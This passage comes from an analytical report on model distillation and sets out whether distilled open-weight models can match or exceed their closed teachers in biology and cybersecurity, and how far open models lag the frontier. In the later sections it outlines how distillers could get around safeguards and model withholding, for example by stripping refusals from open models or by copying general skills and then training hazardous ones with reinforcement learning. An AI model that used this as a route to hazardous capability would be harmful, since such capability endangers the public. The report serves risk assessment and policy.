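$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

The attempts are independent when $\alpha = 1$, but if $\alpha$ were 0.5 (an invented value), 100 attempts would be equivalent to only ten independent ones. From their fit to the data, they estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest set. They think that many attempts would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws but would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

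### How much the 2025 result still tells us

OpenAI found small gains in cybersecurity, but GLM-5.3 later improved far more there through post-training alone, so OpenAI's result did not reflect a lasting limit. The biology result might also change with a newer model and more training data, though probably by less, because biology has fewer tasks that a machine can check.

The attacker in OpenAI's study was also weaker than the developers accused of distillation, who can build a model like gpt-oss from scratch and have far more to spend on training it. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and notes that OpenAI excluded better-resourced actors from the review's scope.

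OpenAI's conclusion that the trained model stayed below its "High" risk level is harder to check than the comparison with o3. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds but didn't share them. METR also pointed out that o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests, so the judgement may have depended heavily on the fourth, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures.

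*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* still placed the trained model below o3 in its abstract when it was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Written tests and laboratory work

These scores all come from written tests, which may be a poor guide to how much a model helps in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble a more dangerous project. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

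Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Pooled results from all the tasks suggested that the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with the models also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The models in the trial had done well on written biology tests, so the result suggests that these tests overstate how much a model helps a novice. One reason may be that novices can't tell good advice from bad. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe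 in text.

But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two in five people with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and more skilled users might have got more help from them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is reasonable evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about trained scientists or the models of late 2026.

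The trial did not compare open and closed models, and such a comparison would be even harder to run. If 10% of people succeeded with the teacher's help and 5% with the student's (invented numbers), a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Laboratory results are an impractical reward for RL because they take so much time to produce. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours in total, and produced nine complete successes.

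### Tests of 2026 models

No public study appears to have repeated OpenAI's experiment with a leading open model from 2026, though developers have published more limited tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that Meta's open Code World Model performs at or below the level of similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, in biology and chemistry. This comparison doesn't show how far any of these models is from a closed teacher.

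*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model, Beam, with 12 open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. On a test of specialised biology knowledge, it counts refusals separately from wrong answers, which helps show whether a low score reflects refusal or inability. But Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b graded three of the tests and were also among the models compared. Beam's developer rates its own model's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as limited. The comparison again leaves out the closed teachers.

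*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes independent tests of a closed model, including a version without biological safeguards. The model remained highly capable, but it did better than earlier models in some areas and worse in others, with no distinct jump. Progress in biology may have slowed, or these tests may no longer separate the best models well. In either case, a student could catch up on the tests more easily than if the teacher's scores kept rising. SecureBio and Beam's developer both used a test called BioTIER, so a direct comparison between open models and an unrestricted closed one looks feasible.

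Government tests of open models, including those by UK AISI and CAISI, have focused on cybersecurity. CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on FrontierScience, which measures general scientific reasoning in biology, chemistry and physics, not hazardous capability. Such scores are a poor guide to ability in a hazardous domain, since GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on science questions but was far worse at developing exploits.

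The evidence in biology and chemistry is much weaker than in cybersecurity, where two governments have compared recent open models with closed ones. The closest equivalent in biology is one company's 2025 test of its own model, which probably wasn't distilled from o3 in the relevant sense and didn't clearly outperform it. There is even less evidence for chemistry. A distilled model could plausibly match its teacher on written biology questions, but there is no public evidence that one has become more useful than its teacher in a laboratory, and almost nobody has run a test that could detect this.

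## How close to the frontier a distilled open model can come

A student can pass its teacher and still be well behind the best closed models, which keep improving while the student is in training.

### A simple account of the student's level

Write $T$ for the teacher's level when the distiller collected its answers, $I$ for what the student loses through imperfect imitation, and $G$ for what it gains from its own RL and from tools that the teacher doesn't have. The student's level is then

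$$S = T - I + G$$

The student passes its teacher if $G$ is larger than $I$, but reaching the frontier takes more. Suppose the teacher was the best closed model when it came out, it is $a$ months old when the student comes out, and the best closed models improve by $r$ points a month. The frontier has moved up by $ra$ points since the teacher's release, so the student is behind it by

$$ra + I - G$$

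Dividing by $r$ gives the frontier lag in months, $a + (I-G)/r$.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a rough value for $r$. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into this index by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. A teacher that led the field four months ago is therefore about 5 points behind the frontier, and a student has to exceed it by that much to catch up.

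The table assumes a four-month-old teacher and an imitation loss of 3 points (an invented number):

| Student's own gains | Compared with the teacher | Compared with the frontier | Frontier lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.0 below | 7.7 below | 6.6 months |
| 3 points | level | 4.7 below | 4.0 months |
| 5 points | 2.0 above | 2.7 below | 2.3 months |
| 7.7 points | 4.7 above | level | none |

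This is only an illustration, because the ECI measures general ability and doesn't specifically cover any hazardous domain. The terms also affect each other, since a stronger teacher can be harder to imitate. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the leading fully open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model, often a surprising choice, tends to work best.

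How close a distilled model can come to the frontier depends heavily on the teacher's age, and just as much on how fast the frontier is rising. Epoch AI notes that even a follower who knew exactly how to reproduce a new closed model would need perhaps three months for the training run, and the frontier would rise another 3.5 points in that time. A distiller who only adds fine-tuning data to an existing model can move faster. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose about 6 points a year, so a four-month-old teacher would have been only 2 points behind. If progress in closed models slowed again, students would get much closer to the frontier even if distillation worked no better than it does now.

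Kimi K3 may be a real case of a student that passed its teacher without reaching the frontier. Epoch AI gives it a score of 157.3. Its main teacher is unknown, but the candidates' scores are public:

| Possible teacher | Release in 2026 | ECI score | Kimi K3 compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 2.3 above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 1.4 above |
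| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 0.4 below |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 5.2 below |

If Opus 4.6 was the teacher, K3 outscored its teacher but was still about 5 points below Fable 5, the highest-scoring closed model on Epoch AI's list when K3 came out. The differences between K3 and the three Opus models are too small to be reliable, since K3's score is uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction.

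Epoch AI's release date for Fable 5 is three weeks earlier than the one Moonshot's Randy Xian gave, so Moonshot may have had five weeks with the model rather than two. Lambert still thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have much influence on K3 as a teacher.

### How far behind open models have been

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day up to 28 May, its researchers took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted a closed model as not significantly better if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of datasets simulated by resampling the benchmark scores.

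That test is generous. When the researchers required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. This stricter figure seems closer to the truth, because they also found an average gap of 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier used the generous test and found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025.

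Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, got shorter lags with a different method. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and its lag had grown to 93 days.

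A lag counted this way grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so it grew over those 29 days even though K3.1 Pro didn't get worse. If an open model starts 64 days behind and the next record-setting one arrives 60 days later, the average lag over that period is 94 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes this waiting time, but Raschka's release-day figures don't. Those figures range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December, with Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

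The choice of index can matter even more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's main index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on its preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index, and Chinese developers have concentrated on these skills. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the lag was about six months, and at least four. He thought K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, as one would expect if distillation had helped, since distillation mostly replaces work in the later stages of training.

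Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are at least partly private. For each benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each of a series of score thresholds. The current lag is four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers may have trained on public questions, or on tasks very similar to them.

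Testing faults may account for part of that difference. To keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese open models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. But such faults would have to be large and common to explain a difference of about four months.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. For reasoning models, an open model matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. For agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six.

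Those figures suggest that open models are catching up faster, but a fall from 8.5 months to six is not a halving, and three eras are too few to establish a pattern. An open model that catches up with the first model of an era may also still trail the frontier. By the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The comparison of public and private benchmarks shows the opposite trend: the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

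Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) predicted when the gap would close by extending a line through the shrinking lags on Artificial Analysis's main index until it reached zero. The forecast failed, since Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, though he used a different index from the same company.

### Why a steady lag fits both views

Even if open models have stayed roughly four months behind the frontier for years, that lag alone doesn't show that a distilled model can't exceed its teacher. An example with two hypothetical developers illustrates this.

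The first developer trains on a teacher that is three months old when the student comes out. The student scores 1.2 points below the teacher, which is about one month of frontier progress, so it is four months behind the frontier. The second developer uses a six-month-old teacher and does much more RL. Its student scores 2.3 points above the teacher, which makes up for about two of the six months, so it is also four months behind. If both developers repeat the process with newer teachers, both stay four months behind, even though only the second developer's students outscore their teachers.

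A third developer could have the same lag without distilling anything, by doing its own research with less computing power. Measured lags combine the age of the teacher, the losses from imitation and the gains from later training, and outsiders can see only the total.

Thezvi notes that K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the trend line for earlier Chinese models, which suggests that distilling newer Claude models didn't produce a sudden jump. Epoch AI's later score is almost two points higher. However, earlier Chinese models may have benefited from distillation too, in which case the trend line already includes its effect.

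### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way for a developer to compensate for having less computing power than the leader. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed by several-fold, but probably not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. If the reduction were fourfold (an invented figure), a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could do about as well as one that had 40% of it and didn't use distillation.

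Epoch AI admits that the evidence for this estimate is thin. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's small "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The first example measures training data and the second model size, and neither converts directly into computing power. OpenAI also has full access to its own teacher models.

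Epoch AI's third example is the student models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. To reach a given score, distillation needed several times less computing power than ordinary pretraining on GPQA, a science test, and at least a hundred times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI says these students learned from R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek trained them on written answers. The result is therefore more relevant to closed teachers than Epoch AI suggests, although those answers included R1's full reasoning.

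The savings may also be shrinking. Distillation typically supplies around a million prompts with good answers, and Lambert argues that these examples contribute less to a model's final performance now that RL contributes more. He also doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest closed models as graders during RL, because it would cost too much and the grades are unreliable.

Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model is new to a field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead. A developer that is behind could collect answers from a frontier model, use them to get started, and then improve its model through its own training. Offensive cybersecurity could be such a field for an open model, but the teacher, as served to users, refuses many of the most relevant questions.

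### Whether a hazardous domain is easier to catch up in

Epoch AI expects much larger savings for someone who wants only one narrow skill. An open model could therefore catch up more easily in a hazardous domain than in general ability, since an attacker doesn't need it to be good at unrelated tasks. So far, measurements support this only for short, self-contained tasks.

GLM-5.2 is a good test because it can be compared with the same closed models in both general ability and cyber ability. It scores 152.0 on the ECI, which measures general ability, putting it 3 points below Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 points above Opus 4.5. On AISI's short cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which is better than its ECI score would suggest. But on the simulated network, it only matched Opus 4.5, despite scoring higher on the ECI.

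Long attacks may depend on broad abilities, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, that are hard to acquire by practising one skill. Clark, discussing AISI's results in *Import AI 465*, similarly suggests that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones.

A model's cyber ability also depends on its developer's priorities. Kimi K3 is almost level with Opus 4.8 on the ECI but scored lower on ExploitBench, whereas GLM-5.3 scored well above Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench after two months of further post-training. A developer can evidently raise a model's cyber ability substantially without waiting for its general ability to improve.

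On average, though, open models don't seem to be closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than elsewhere. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3 as the best open model on a cyber version of the ECI, at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counted back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release in August, the lag at release was about two months shorter. Either way, the lag is similar to the general one and to AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which developers have little reason to train for. This suggests that a skill isn't easy to copy just because it is narrow.

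These figures describe general-purpose models. Someone who spent a whole RL budget on one hazardous skill might do better, particularly in cybersecurity, where results can be checked automatically. This is less likely to work in biology. In Epoch AI's example, the savings were enormous for competition maths, where a student model can learn a method and apply it to many problems. They were much smaller for science questions, which require more knowledge, and hazardous biology is probably more like the science questions.

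A model can also be dangerous without being near the frontier. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits from published Firefox security fixes before users had received the updates. The risk to those users doesn't depend on how much better the newest closed model is.

### Teachers that outsiders can't use

Developers sometimes keep their best models private. Distillers then have to use an older teacher, and open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones include only models with enough public benchmark results, so they leave out private models.

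Claude Mythos Preview is an example. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, and a restricted group of outside users followed on 7 April. Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about equally capable, became public on 9 June. For 105 days, then, Anthropic had a model that most distillers couldn't question. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by 4 points in that time. If a developer keeps its best model private for $w$ months, the student's distance from the private frontier is

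$$r(a+w) + I - G$$

so a student that had drawn level with the best public model would still be 4 points behind.

Long delays before release are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. If the delay stays about the same, it adds a constant amount to the lag and doesn't affect the trend. But if developers start withholding their strongest models for longer, public comparisons could show open models catching up while the real gap grows.

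In July 2026 scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and predicted that they would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its restricted release. Extending Moonshot's or Z.AI's own trend gave a date around the end of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have caught up with Mythos Preview sooner, since Raschka found it level with Fable 5.1 in early November, seven months after the restricted release. But K3 did much better on Artificial Analysis's main index than on the ECI, the scale scaling01 used, so K3.1 Pro might still be below Mythos Preview on the ECI.

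A developer can also serve a model to everyone while withholding its most dangerous abilities. AISI disabled GPT-6 Astra's safeguards for its tests. Ordinary customers can't disable them, so a distiller can't copy the attacks Astra carried out in those tests. But the distiller can still collect Astra's answers on programming, debugging and planning, which attacks also require, and then develop the missing skills using RL on tasks with automatic checks.

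In the simple account, such safeguards lower $T$ in the hazardous domain but hardly change it for general skills, so the student's own gains have to cover most of the difference. Kimi K3's weakness at developing exploits is consistent with a student that hadn't yet made those gains. Withholding the whole model is more effective because it also denies distillers the general skills, but then the developer can't sell it to the public.

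Withholding also works less well once a capable open model exists. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from than closed ones, and that developers increasingly don't need Claude or GPT as teachers. Users of an open model can see its full reasoning and token probabilities, and can remove its refusals. Once one open model has hazardous skills, other developers could therefore distil them from it, whatever closed developers withhold. But that model would be months behind the frontier, so its students would still need large gains of their own to reach the best closed models.
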